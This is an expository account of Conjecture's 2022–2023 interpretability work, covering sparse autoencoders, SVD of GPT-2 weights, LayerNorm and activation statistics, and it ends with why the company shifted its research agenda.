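Fixing the length of the columns prevents training from lowering the penalty by rescaling alone. Otherwise, training could make every column ten times longer and every coefficient ten times smaller, which would cut the penalty by 90% without changing the reconstruction.

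The three features in the plane show why the penalty helps. The table compares the true dictionary with the same dictionary rotated by 60 degrees. Each bracket lists the three coefficients that rebuild the data point exactly.

| Dictionary entries at | Code for A | Code for B | Code for C | L1 cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 120°, 240° | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 60°, 180°, 300° | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |

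Both dictionaries rebuild the data perfectly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. The penalty is lower for the true dictionary because it needs only one entry per point. Dictionaries between the two have intermediate penalties. A dictionary turned θ degrees from the true one, up to 60, has a penalty of 2cos(60° − θ) per point, which is 1.73 at 30 degrees and 1.29 at 10 degrees. Training makes small improvements, so it can keep lowering the penalty until it reaches the true dictionary.

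The penalty also makes the estimated feature strengths too small. A reader of the post gave the example of a single feature with a true strength of 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess, the best guess is 1.5. In Conjecture's loss, the best coefficient for a feature that overlaps with no others is too low by αd/(2J), and such a feature gets a coefficient of zero if its true strength is below that amount.

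A more serious problem arises when features occur together. Suppose A and B always fire together at strength 1. Their sum is an arrow of length 1 at 60 degrees. The penalty is 1 for a dictionary with one merged entry at that angle and 2 for a dictionary with the true pair of entries, so it now favours the wrong dictionary.

Two properties that always occur together are arguably a single feature, as far as anyone can learn from the data, but features that only sometimes occur together can be merged too. A dictionary with spare entries can hold A, B and a merged entry, and using the merged entry whenever both are present lowers the sparsity penalty. Even if A and B are at right angles, the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) later demonstrated a related failure in toy models, where an autoencoder allowed to use too few entries at once reconstructs the data better by mixing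 correlated features than by learning the correct ones.

### The toy experiment: 512 features in 256 dimensions

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested the method on synthetic data, as Anthropic had, so that they could compare the features it recovered with the true ones. For the true features, they picked 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of, on average, 5 of these directions, each scaled by a random number between 0 and 1. Huben put the number of data points at about 15 million.

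Some features in a real network are much more common than others, so the team made the probabilities fall exponentially from the first feature to the last, then rescaled them to keep the average at 5.

They also wanted correlated features, so they took one sample from a correlated random distribution and used it to set each feature's probability of switching on. A reader pointed out that this correlates only the probabilities. Once those are fixed, each feature switches on independently, and knowing that one is on does not help predict whether another is. Sharkey agreed, and thought that features in language models almost certainly do tend to fire together. The toy data therefore did not test whether the autoencoder would merge features that fire together.

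To score a dictionary, the team used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

G is the number of true features, F_g is one of them and D_j is a dictionary entry. The MMCS is the average cosine of the angle between each true feature and the dictionary entry closest to it in angle. Training can put the entries in any order, but this doesn't affect the score. In the three-feature example, the true dictionary scores 1. The turned dictionary scores only 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees, although it rebuilds the data perfectly.

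A middling MMCS score is weak evidence that training has recovered the true features. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (2023), Pierre Peigné measured MMCS on similar toy data before any training. The score was below 0.3 with the original initialisation, which sets the dictionary entries at right angles as far as possible, and about 0.65 when Peigné filled the dictionary with samples of the data. The samples scored higher because each data point mixes only a few features, so it already points roughly towards its strongest one. A trained dictionary that scored 0.65 would therefore be no closer to the true features than raw data. In the runs with 256 and 512 features in 128 dimensions, Peigné trained until the score reached 0.99.

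In Conjecture's experiment, a dictionary of 512 entries recovered the true features almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. The autoencoder used too few entries at once when α was larger and too many when it was smaller. With a smaller α, it could still reconstruct the data well, so a low reconstruction error did not guarantee that it had found the right features.

Dictionaries with fewer than 512 entries did worse. Larger ones did almost as well as the right size, up to about eight times the number of true features, and the score kept falling slowly after that. This was encouraging because nobody knows the right size for a real network, and the result suggested that researchers could just choose a large dictionary.

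However, the score ignores every entry that isn't the best match for some true feature. A dictionary of 4,096 entries could contain the 512 correct directions and 3,584 duplicates, mergers or useless directions, and still score 1. The team acknowledged the problem with duplicates. Extra entries are a bigger problem with a real network, because researchers would not know which entries to keep.

The toy data was also easy because its features interfered little with one another. Two random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/16. When five features are active, their combined overlap with an inactive one is typically about 0.08, compared with an average strength of 0.5 for an active feature. An encoder with a slightly negative bias can therefore remove most of the false readings and lose only the weakest true ones. Several readers thought twice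 as many features as dimensions was too few. Sharkey replied that strong interference was clearly more realistic, and that its absence probably explained much of the difference between the toy data and the language model.

Earlier theory gave the result some support. Conjecture's team cited a textbook proof by John Wright and Yi Ma that L1 minimisation can recover the features in a sparse mixture, and 2022 work by Whittington and colleagues showing that autoencoders recover the true features under conditions that include sparse, non-negative coefficients. But neither the team nor other researchers they asked thought it obvious that such a simple encoder would do this in practice. Classical sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for each data point, whereas this encoder must find them in a single step.

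A denoising autoencoder, which has to produce clean data from a noisy copy, also recovered the features without an L1 penalty, in a simpler test where the features were equally common and uncorrelated. It usually scored very slightly lower than the L1 version and was more sensitive to the amount of noise than the L1 version was to α, so the team kept the penalty.

### Choosing the settings without an answer key

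Researchers can't calculate MMCS against true features in a real network, so they have to choose α and the dictionary size J without it. The team looked for measurements that would indicate the right settings in the toy data and that they could also make on a language model.

One indicator was the number of dead entries, whose coefficients stay at zero over a long run of data. In the toy runs, dead entries almost never appeared while the dictionary had no more entries than there were features. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. Someone who didn't know the number of features could therefore enlarge the dictionary until dead entries appeared. In the toy data, this gave settings inside the range where recovery was best.

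The team also looked at what it called loss stickiness. As α rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly level for a while and then jumps. The L1 term also levels off for a while, then falls to zero once the penalty has switched off every entry. MMCS was high where the two level stretches overlapped. This makes sense if the dictionary has found the true features, because a somewhat heavier penalty then can't push it towards a set of directions with a lower loss. But it was hard to judge the dictionary size this way, and the team's method of combining the two losses into one plot was confusing. The team dropped that method in its next update.

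They also compared dictionaries of different sizes. Two dictionaries trained separately should agree if both have found the true features, since there is only one correct set but many incorrect ones. In the three-feature example, two correct dictionaries have an MMCS of 1, while one turned by 20 degrees and another turned by 50 have an MMCS of 0.87, the cosine of the 30-degree angle between them. The team expected a dictionary's agreement with larger ones to peak when it was the right size, and they reported that it did.

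Huben read the same plot differently, noting that agreement seemed highest at α = 0.18 with a dictionary half the right size. Huben's explanation was that a small dictionary learns the most common features and leaves out the rest, instead of learning combinations of features. A larger dictionary would contain the same common features, so the two would agree. Peigné also suspected that rare features take longest to learn. If this is right, agreement is evidence that the matching entries are real features, but it doesn't show how many features are still missing.

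The plots for the toy data shared a diagonal pattern, in which larger dictionaries needed larger penalties because the loss divided the penalty by J. In the shortfall formula above, αd/(2J) is α/4 for a dictionary of 512 entries but only α/32 for one of 4,096, so the larger dictionary needs an α eight times larger to get the same effect. The team concluded from the pattern that they had to search over dictionary size and penalty at once.

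In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), Logan Riggs and a collaborator repeated the toy experiments and released their code because Conjecture's was proprietary. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), they then removed the division and found that the same penalty worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly" in a comment on the interim report and said it had made the search harder than necessary.

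### The small language model

The team then applied the method to a language model with 31 million parameters and six layers, which they had trained on Wikipedia text. The model represents each token with 256 numbers, known as its residual stream, and each layer computes 1,024 neuron activations from them. The team trained the autoencoders on these activations. The comparison below is for the second layer, which was roughly typical.

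| Measurement | Toy data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead entries | Appeared once the dictionary was too large | None, even in the largest dictionaries |
| Loss stickiness | Peaks near the best penalty | A flat region but no clear peaks |
| Agreement with larger dictionaries | High at suitable settings | Low, with a faint band of higher values |

The lack of dead entries, taken at face value, suggested that the layer had more than 100,000 features, or about 390 for each dimension of the residual stream. The team did not rule this out, partly because the model already had to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens. However, the other measurements did not support the figure. Huben read the loss plot as showing a large improvement at around 1,000 entries and a flat region at around 32,000.

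An undertrained autoencoder could also have no dead entries, because its surplus entries have not had time to die. The team considered this possibility. The low agreement is stronger evidence that something was wrong. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions, and counting features is of little use if they change with the size of the dictionary. Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific number, because many readers took it more seriously than the team's warnings justified.

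The team listed several possible reasons for the mismatch. The dictionaries might have been too small, or the autoencoders undertrained. Real activations might contain noise, or a feature might be spread over a range of directions instead of a single one. The toy features could also point in any direction, including negative ones, whereas the outputs of real neurons are usually positive. More work could have fixed any of these, except the possibility that the model has no consistent feature directions to find.

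Conjecture published early, but it was not the only group training autoencoders to find sparse features. Tristan Hume commented that his team at Anthropic had been doing the same and was having similar trouble. On synthetic data, the loss had a clear bend that indicated the right dictionary size, but they had not found one on real data.

The team also worried about cost. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, a dictionary of 100,000 entries needs about 102 million parameters in the encoder and as many in the decoder, or roughly 205 million altogether. The whole model has only 31 million. The team thought that if this ratio stayed the same or grew, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. Researchers would also want to repeat the process many times during training, to catch dangerous changes as they appeared. For these reasons, the team wrote that building models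 without superposition, Anthropic's other suggestion, looked increasingly attractive. They still thought sparse coding was worth pursuing, partly because it could help them design such models.

### The April 2023 update

The team had little time for the project after December. On 30 April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted *Minor sparse coding update*, a short set of slides about work from January and February. They had made the language model much smaller and the toy data harder. The new model still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and each layer had 64 neurons. The toy data now had 512 features in 64 dimensions, or eight per dimension, and the typical overlap between two features rose from 1/16 to 1/8. Feature probabilities now followed a power law, which falls more slowly than an exponential, so rare features appeared more often.

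This time the plots for the toy data and the language model were much more alike. The team suspected that the earlier plots had differed because the autoencoders were severely undertrained. That is plausible, since it is much easier to train an autoencoder thoroughly on a small model. But they had changed both the toy data and the language model, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

They estimated, "very, very tentatively", that the third layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. That is at most 64 per dimension of the residual stream, compared with 390 for the earlier model. The two models are too different for this estimate to refute the earlier figure, but it is another reason to doubt that figure.

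They also estimated from a sample of labels that about 600 of the features were easy to label. The slides list 31 dictionary entries, with descriptions based on the text that activated each one most strongly. One entry responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr", and others to Greek letters, decimal points in inequalities, and the 9 in dates such as 1945. Most of the listed entries concern a single token, which is unsurprising for a model that represents each token with only 16 numbers.

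Sharkey and colleagues marked six of the 31 sampled entries as polysemantic, some with question marks, and thought a seventh might be dead. Several others had labels that cover unrelated things, such as "parking" and "Im", or August, March and the word "section". The figure of 600 depends on how strictly one counts these entries. The sample is also small. If 60% of it were easy to label, the true share could well be anywhere from 45% to 75%, or about 460 to 770 of the dictionary's 1,024 entries.

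Riggs's replication used a similar model with a residual stream of 32 dimensions and 128 neurons per layer. It confirmed that autoencoders of different sizes kept finding some of the same directions, and showed why the average agreement had been hard to interpret. The scores fell into two groups. Some entries had an almost identical match in a larger dictionary, while others scored between about 0.25 and 0.4, which is what random directions scored in a simulation by Huben. The average is 0.65 if half the entries score 1 and the other half score 0.3, but it is also 0.65 if every entry scores 0.65, which would mean something quite different.

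Most entries in a dictionary of 512 had a close match. In a dictionary of 2,048, most did not, but the number that did was still larger than in the smaller dictionary, and many of the unmatched entries were never active. These results are better evidence than the plots in the interim report that the autoencoders were finding something stable in a language model, but they only partly supported the undertraining explanation. Agreement rose with further training, but so slowly that *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* left open whether the larger dictionaries would ever converge.

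The features recovered in the replication were spread over about 85 of the 128 neurons on average, slightly more than random directions were, so labelling the neurons one at a time would have missed them. Researchers had expected each feature to depend on only a few neurons, because this would let the network use their thresholds to screen out interference. Either the theory was wrong about how these networks handle interference, or some of the recovered directions were not quite the ones the network uses.

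Neither Conjecture's work nor the replication had yet tested whether autoencoder features were easier to understand than neurons. Some neurons also have clear labels, and people easily find themes in a handful of examples, so a list of sensible descriptions is weak evidence that features are easier to understand unless neurons are described in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues listed comparisons with neurons and with random directions among their next steps.

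They also planned to switch individual features on and off, or swap them, and see how the model's behaviour changed. An autoencoder learns only to rebuild activations, so it can find a direction that describes the data well but plays no part in the model's later computation. Sharkey later thought the method probably missed the features that mattered most to the network's function, and that those it found were probably too fine-grained. Connecting the features into an account of how the model computes its answers was a later step in the plan.

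Conjecture's policy at the time was to publish rough results quickly, which some critics objected to. Sharkey defended the policy in this case because two groups, one of them at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders on language models the following year. Sharkey estimated that the interim report had saved this line of research 0.1 to 4 months.

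## Short studies of weights, normalisation and activation statistics

In November 2022 Conjecture decided to run shorter research cycles. That winter its interpretability team published several quick posts, including the interim report on sparse autoencoders. The others covered things that are easy to look up in an open language model: its weights, the normalisation step between its layers, and the overall statistics of its activations.

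In their November post, Beren Millidge and Sid Black looked for meaningful directions in the weights instead of the activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, so they can be analysed without running the model on any text. Millidge and Black used the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method in linear algebra.

### Splitting a weight matrix into directions

SVD rewrites a layer's table of weights, the matrix W, as a product of three others:

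W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are input directions at right angles to one another, and the columns of U are output directions, also at right angles. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The same formula can be written as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input points along v, multiplies that by σ, and outputs the result along u. Take the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (−2, 1.5):

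| Term | Input direction v | Singular value σ | Output direction u | Rows of σuvᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (1, 0) | (3, 4) and (0, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (−2, 1.5) |

The two terms add up to W, which maps (0.6, 0.8) to (5, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 2.5).

Millidge and Black interpreted each output direction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which turns a language model's final activation into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. They then listed the tokens with the highest scores. This is possible for any layer because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. They did the same with the input directions of matrices that take their input from the residual stream.

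Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with the vectors "puppy" (1, 0.1), "kitten" (0.9, −0.1), "court" (0.1, 1) and "lawsuit" (−0.1, 0.9). The first output direction gives "puppy" and "kitten" scores of 1 and 0.9 and the two legal words scores near zero. The second does the reverse. A single neuron's output is a column of W, and the second column, (4, 1.5), gives all four words positive scores. The singular vectors therefore separate two topics that the neuron mixes. The numbers were chosen to produce this separation, but nothing guarantees it in a real model, so Millidge and Black had to check whether it happens.

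### What the word lists contained

They worked mainly with GPT2-medium, which has 24 blocks, each with an attention layer of 16 heads and a feedforward layer. In each head, the QK matrix determines which earlier words the head takes information from, and the OV matrix transforms that information. The method worked on the OV matrices and on the input and output matrices of the feedforward layers. It failed on the QK matrices, perhaps because attention depends more on syntax and position than on meaning.

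Many heads had a broad subject, and their singular vectors covered different parts of it. In layer 22, one head's lists covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in that layer covered places, with a stray list about computer operating systems. Each direction also has a negative end with its own list, and sometimes the two ends had opposite themes, such as fire and ice. The first singular vector usually merely separated the most common words from the rarest. Random matrices gave lists with no theme.

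Millidge and Black estimated that 70% to 80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers were interpretable. For the first of two counts, they spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, the top 40 from each layer's feedforward input matrix. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70% to 80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme. The interpretable share rose steadily with depth, and was low in around the first five layers.

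They then had GPT-3 name a theme for each list from the top 30 directions of the feedforward matrices in GPT2-small, medium and large, and used a second prompt to check each answer. The share of directions that passed again rose with depth, from 40–50% to 80–90%. The post calls it a major inconsistency that GPT-3 passed about the same share at every rank, whereas in the check by hand the first direction usually had no clear theme and the later ones became less clear.

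The prompt may explain part of it. Its first worked example labels a list of common words and punctuation marks "prepositions", and the human labellers rejected lists of that kind. Millidge and Black knew that GPT-3 tended to invent themes. They didn't report how often it found one in lists from a random matrix, so it is hard to say how much that tendency inflated the automatic count.

### The editing test and the objections

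If a direction stands for a topic, deleting its term from the sum should remove the topic. In the small example, deleting the second term leaves the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), so the layer can no longer add anything towards "court" or "lawsuit". Millidge and Black deleted the "fire" direction from a head in layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". The word's log-probability fell much more than when they deleted other directions from the same head, and it rose when they deleted the "ice" direction.

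This is the best evidence in the post because it concerns the model's behaviour and not just how a list looks. But the effect was local, and removing a direction from one head or layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, since many layers do similar work. One reader suggested removing every "fire" direction at once and measuring how much worse the model did on sentences that end in "fire". The authors liked the idea and said they would work along those lines.

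Another commenter pointed out that singular vectors are unstable when two singular values are close. If the second singular value in the example were 5 instead of 2.5, the matrix would have rows (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and any two perpendicular input directions would give an equally valid decomposition. A little noise in the weights could then replace a pets direction and a law direction with two mixtures of them. The authors replied that their plot had made the singular values look closer together than they were. An OV matrix in this model has only 64 nonzero singular values, and these were reasonably well spaced. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, which adds the method to a widely used interpretability library, nevertheless warns that numerical instability can make results differ between devices.

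Like principal component analysis, SVD can't find more directions than there are dimensions. The authors acknowledged this limit and said a parallel project on sparse coding was meant to address it. They hoped that where a model packs similar features close together, a singular vector would at least find a useful average of them. They also accepted that the model might use mixtures of several singular vectors, and their method could not rule this out.

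The broadest objection came from a reader who knew latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents. It applies SVD to a table of how often each word appears in each document, and it too produces themed lists, sometimes with opposites at the two ends, even though the table involves no language processing. A tidy word list may therefore reflect which words tend to occur together and tell us little about what a layer computes. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives this some support. It applied SVD to the unembedding matrix alone, in GPT-OSS, Gemma and Qwen models, and found themed word groups there. A layer's singular vector can thus produce a sensible list just by lying near one of the unembedding's own axes.

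### How the method fared later

Conjecture itself tried the lists on Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released with copies saved throughout training. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training*, from February 2023, reported that many directions were interpretable there too, though less cleanly than in GPT-2. The lists were meaningless early in training and matched the final lists exactly only near the end. Even readable lists changed in meaning as training went on. A slight rotation of a direction can change which tokens make the top 20, so the late exact matches are weaker evidence of when the model learned its concepts than they might seem.

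Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, gave the approach a much harder test. They decomposed every attention and feedforward matrix in GPT-2 Small and trained a scaling factor between 0 and 1 for each singular direction, turning off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the right answer is Jerry. With about 9% of the directions left on, its accuracy on this task was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model.

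A few singular directions can account for much of a behaviour, but they weren't the largest ones. The chosen set reproduced the model's predictions much better than the method's baseline of top-ranked directions. This is evidence against the assumption that the directions a matrix stretches most are the ones that matter most. The result was weaker on a task about comparing numbers, where the exact-match score was only 0.33. Useful directions did appear in the QK matrices, where Millidge and Black's word lists had failed. Ahmad and colleagues interpreted directions by the words that activated them in real prompts, and in one head they found a direction that separated people's names from actions.

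Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested whether the word list obtained by applying the unembedding matrix to a direction predicts that direction's effect. They added output directions to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting change in token scores with the list. For the feedforward layers, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers and about 0.91 in the last layer. This fits the 2022 finding that lists get clearer with depth. It may be because an early layer's output passes through many more layers before it affects the token scores, which makes the unembedding matrix a poor guide to its effect.

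Their other result makes the original method look worse than it is. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns, decomposed the blocks separately, and reported that the resulting directions captured far more of a layer's real output than those from the whole matrix. In the feedforward part of layer 12, the block directions captured an average of 12% each, against 1.5% for the whole-matrix directions. With their default settings, each set has 36 directions. The whole-matrix directions are at right angles, so their shares of the output can't add up to more than 100%, which limits the average to 1/36, or 2.8%. The block directions can overlap, so their shares can include the same output more than once, and they must, since 36 times 12% is over 400%. Together, the 36 whole-matrix directions capture just over half of the output.

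Other researchers have reused the decomposition and changed how they interpret it. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied it to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They argue that a list of nearest words is often incomplete, because a direction for a red apple may come out as just "apple" or just "red", so they describe each direction as a weighted sum of a few related concepts. They also improved the model's performance without retraining by strengthening or weakening directions. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) treats one singular vector in each pair from a GPT-2 feedforward matrix as a detector and the other as its effect, and presents this as an alternative to training sparse autoencoders that needs far less compute. Four years after Millidge and Black's work, researchers regularly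 use their basic idea, mostly with better evidence than word lists.

### What LayerNorm can compute

Eric Winsor's *Re-Examining LayerNorm* concerned the rescaling step that Neel Nanda had raised in the polytope dispute. Most researchers treated LayerNorm as housekeeping, because its designers had introduced it to make training stable. For an activation x,

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/s + β

where μ is the mean of the entries of x, s is their standard deviation, γ and β are lists of numbers learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (Real models add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

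For x = (4, 1, 1), subtracting the mean, 2, gives (2, −1, −1). This is a projection that removes the part of x along (1, 1, 1). Dividing by the standard deviation, √2, gives (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). The length of the result is always the square root of the number of entries, here √3, so (8, 2, 2) ends up at the same point. Then γ and β stretch and shift the result, which is an affine map. The projection and the affine map can be merged into the neighbouring weights, but the division can't, because the standard deviation depends on the input.

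Winsor showed that this division can act as an activation function, as ReLU does. For example, suppose points (x, y) lie on a circle of radius 1 and x represents temperature. If a layer multiplies x by 5 before normalising, a mildly warm point at x = 0.5 moves to 0.94 and a mildly cool one at −0.5 moves to −0.94, so a continuous scale becomes close to a binary "hot" or "cold". If the layer instead adds 2 to x, the points at x = 1 and x = −1 both end up at 1, while a point at x = 0 ends up at 0.89. This folds the circle so that very hot and very cold points coincide and are separated from typical temperatures.

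Small networks with normalisation as their only nonlinearity learned to separate classes that are not linearly separable. One with three units per layer separated two interlocking spirals. A deeper one almost completely separated two classes on a sphere divided into eight parts that alternated between them.

Normalising makes activations harder to interpret because it makes the strength of each feature depend on all the others. Suppose an activation contains only one feature, with strength 3. Scaling the activation to length 1 gives that feature a strength of 1. If the activation also contained an unrelated feature at right angles with strength 4, scaling would give the first feature a strength of 0.6, although nothing else about it had changed. A researcher therefore can't say how much one component contributes to the model's answer without knowing what all the others have added. Normalising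 also complicates interpretation based on polytopes, because it bends their flat sides. Winsor thought the field might want to look for alternatives to LayerNorm, but would need a theory of nonlinear activations in any case.

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes the same projection and rescaling as Winsor. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, omits the projection but keeps the rescaling, so Winsor's argument applies to it too. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) finds a use for each step. The projection makes it easier for a model to attend equally to all words. The rescaling puts all the vectors that attention chooses between at the same distance from the origin. Without the rescaling, a vector surrounded by others could never get the highest score.

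A reader of Winsor's post asked whether networks need LayerNorm. Later work showed that GPT-2 performs almost as well without it. Apollo Research's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024) described removing the LayerNorm layers from GPT-2 small one at a time while training continued. The resulting model had a loss of 3.014 on web text, compared with 2.989 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, extended this to every GPT-2 model, with an increase in loss of about 0.03 for the largest.

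This makes it unlikely that GPT-2 relies on LayerNorm for much computation that its other layers couldn't take over. It doesn't contradict Winsor, who showed what normalisation can do in networks with no other nonlinearity. The gain for interpretability has been mixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that removing LayerNorm makes one common measure of each component's direct contribution exact. The researchers had also expected it to improve attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of swapping an activation, but it made no difference.

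### Basic facts about the numbers

In the first of its "basic facts" posts, in January 2023, Conjecture plotted the activations, weights and gradients of GPT-2 models and looked for anything unusual. Its main claim was that nearly all of them followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Readers objected within days. One fitted curves to the plots and found that exponential tails matched some of them much better, meaning that large values were more common than a bell curve predicts.

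Conjecture accepted this correction in its February post. The GPT-2 activations were somewhere between Gaussian and the heavier-tailed logistic distribution. Pythia's developers had initialised its weights as Gaussian, but most of the weight distributions changed shape early in training, those of the feedforward weights within the first few thousand of roughly 143,000 steps. The weights in the attention layers' output matrix stayed close to Gaussian throughout. The correction removed one of the first post's explanations, that weights might barely move from their random starting values.

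A second finding, which has held up better, is that a few dimensions of the residual stream hold values far larger than the rest. The same dimensions stand out for different words and in successive layers, and setting them to zero makes the model's predictions much worse. In Pythia, these outliers grew quickly at the start of training, then levelled off or shrank. They appeared by the third or fourth layer and faded just before the output. Conjecture took this regular pattern as a hint that the outliers serve some purpose and aren't a numerical accident.

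Others had seen these outliers before Conjecture did. Commenters pointed to earlier work on compressing models, which had found outliers essential to the performance of large models. They also pointed to one model, GLM-130B, that reportedly had no outliers. Researchers are still trying to explain such values, as in the 2026 study of massive activations.

The third finding concerns the singular values of GPT-2's weight matrices. When Conjecture plotted them in order of size, they followed a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with a sharp drop at the end. A random matrix gives a very different curve, so the shape comes from training. Word statistics in the training text also followed a power law, and the team guessed that the weights had picked up the pattern from the data. Again, the pattern was partly known. Davis Brown, who had been applying SVD to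 image models at the same time, commented that their singular values had a similar distribution, in line with older work by Martin and Mahoney.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) made the comparison with random matrices rigorous in BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It confirmed that some types of matrix depart strongly from the random prediction while others stay near their starting point. It also found that the departures occur among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, which the 2023 plots had not made clear, and that the directions involved overlap with those along which the model's activations vary. The paper treats this as evidence that the model stores information at both ends. Millidge and Black's counts had covered only the top 30 to 50 directions. In the feedforward matrices they still found readable lists past the 50th direction, but by about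 the 100th most made no sense. They supposed that the model either left the smallest directions unused or used them for patterns too obscure for people to read.

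## Why Conjecture left interpretability

While the interpretability team was publishing these short studies, Conjecture's leaders were moving the company towards a different kind of research. They never published a full explanation, so their reasons have to be inferred from a handful of documents written over two years, most of them mainly about other subjects. When each document was written matters as much as its contents.

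### What Conjecture wrote, and when

In *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*, published on 23 November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues judged that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They wrote that its research had found no new methods for making neural networks more interpretable. Because money was limited, the company would concentrate on a single unifying agenda. Interpretability still had a place in this plan, and they were drafting a post on how it would fit together with the study of language models, research tools and "epistemology" (their name for work on how to do alignment research).

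Twenty days later the interpretability team published its interim report on sparse autoencoders, a method that did recover features from superposition, at least in synthetic data. The leaders may have known about some of this when they wrote their verdict, since they mentioned that the team was writing up several interesting results. But the verdict covers the company's first eight months, when its main interpretability project was the polytope lens, so it is not a considered judgement on sparse autoencoders.

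Conjecture announced its "new primary safety proposal and research direction" in *Cognitive Emulation*, published in late February 2023. The post explains why Conjecture wanted to build AI from bounded parts that people can understand, but doesn't mention that the company was giving up interpretability or explain why. It credits Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, with similar ideas. It also recommends learning everything possible from existing systems before building stronger ones, which could easily be an argument for more interpretability.

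Readers disagreed about whether Conjecture's interpretability work would continue. One guessed that the new agenda would involve a lot of it, with researchers explaining one part of a language model after another until little was mysterious. Another assumed that the old work was over and thought much less of Conjecture for it. This reader argued that a small organisation is valuable for components that others can reuse, such as Conjecture's interpretability research, and that cognitive emulation would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. A third reader welcomed a proposal unlike everyone else's because the field mostly doesn't know how to solve its problem.

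Leahy set out objections to interpretability in a talk at MIT in March 2023, within weeks of the announcement, but didn't post the slides until August. The latest statement is in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2 December 2024), which says that "reverse engineering seems hopeless".

The change seems to have been gradual. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge were still working on sparse autoencoders in January and February 2023, though they had little time for it. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), by two anonymous critics of the company, dates the start of the new agenda to November 2022. Leahy and Alfour wrote in their roadmap that they had been researching "cognitive algorithms" for almost two years, which suggests they began in roughly the same winter.

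### Money for one agenda

The only reason Conjecture's leaders explicitly gave for narrowing the company's research was a shortage of money. They still believed that pursuing more lines of research gave the best chance of success, but they couldn't afford to.

According to the two critics, Conjecture had received about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and had grown from four employees to at least 22. If each employee cost, for illustration, $200,000 a year, 22 employees would cost $4.4 million a year, and $10 million would last a little over two years before any spending on computing. That is enough for a team to pursue one idea seriously, but not for several teams to spend years on different ideas, as the founders had originally hoped.

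Leahy and colleagues had expected more help from the usual funders of alignment research, and approaching them took senior staff much more time than planned. The company also spent a few months trying too hard to make its research easy for funders to follow, which slowed the research. The critics reported that Conjecture had tried to raise another round from investors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and had largely failed.

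FTX, whose founder had invested in Conjecture, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, twelve days before the retrospective. Conjecture had been discussing its plans with FTX's charitable fund that August. In it, Conjecture's leaders referred only to "recent events" and wrote that alignment funding was scarce even without them. The collapse therefore probably worsened the company's existing funding problem.

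Conjecture's leaders responded by building products and looking for more venture capital. They set up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, and in early 2023 the company released Verbalize, a speech transcription program. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, replied to the retrospective that this might be the beginning of the end. Pace thought the company could need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable and would lose its focus on alignment in that time. But Pace was unsure what else Conjecture could do if wealthy donors would not fund it. The leaders expected to avoid losing that focus by having the product team use the company's existing infrastructure without taking resources from research. By the critics' estimate, about a third of the staff were working on products by mid-2023.

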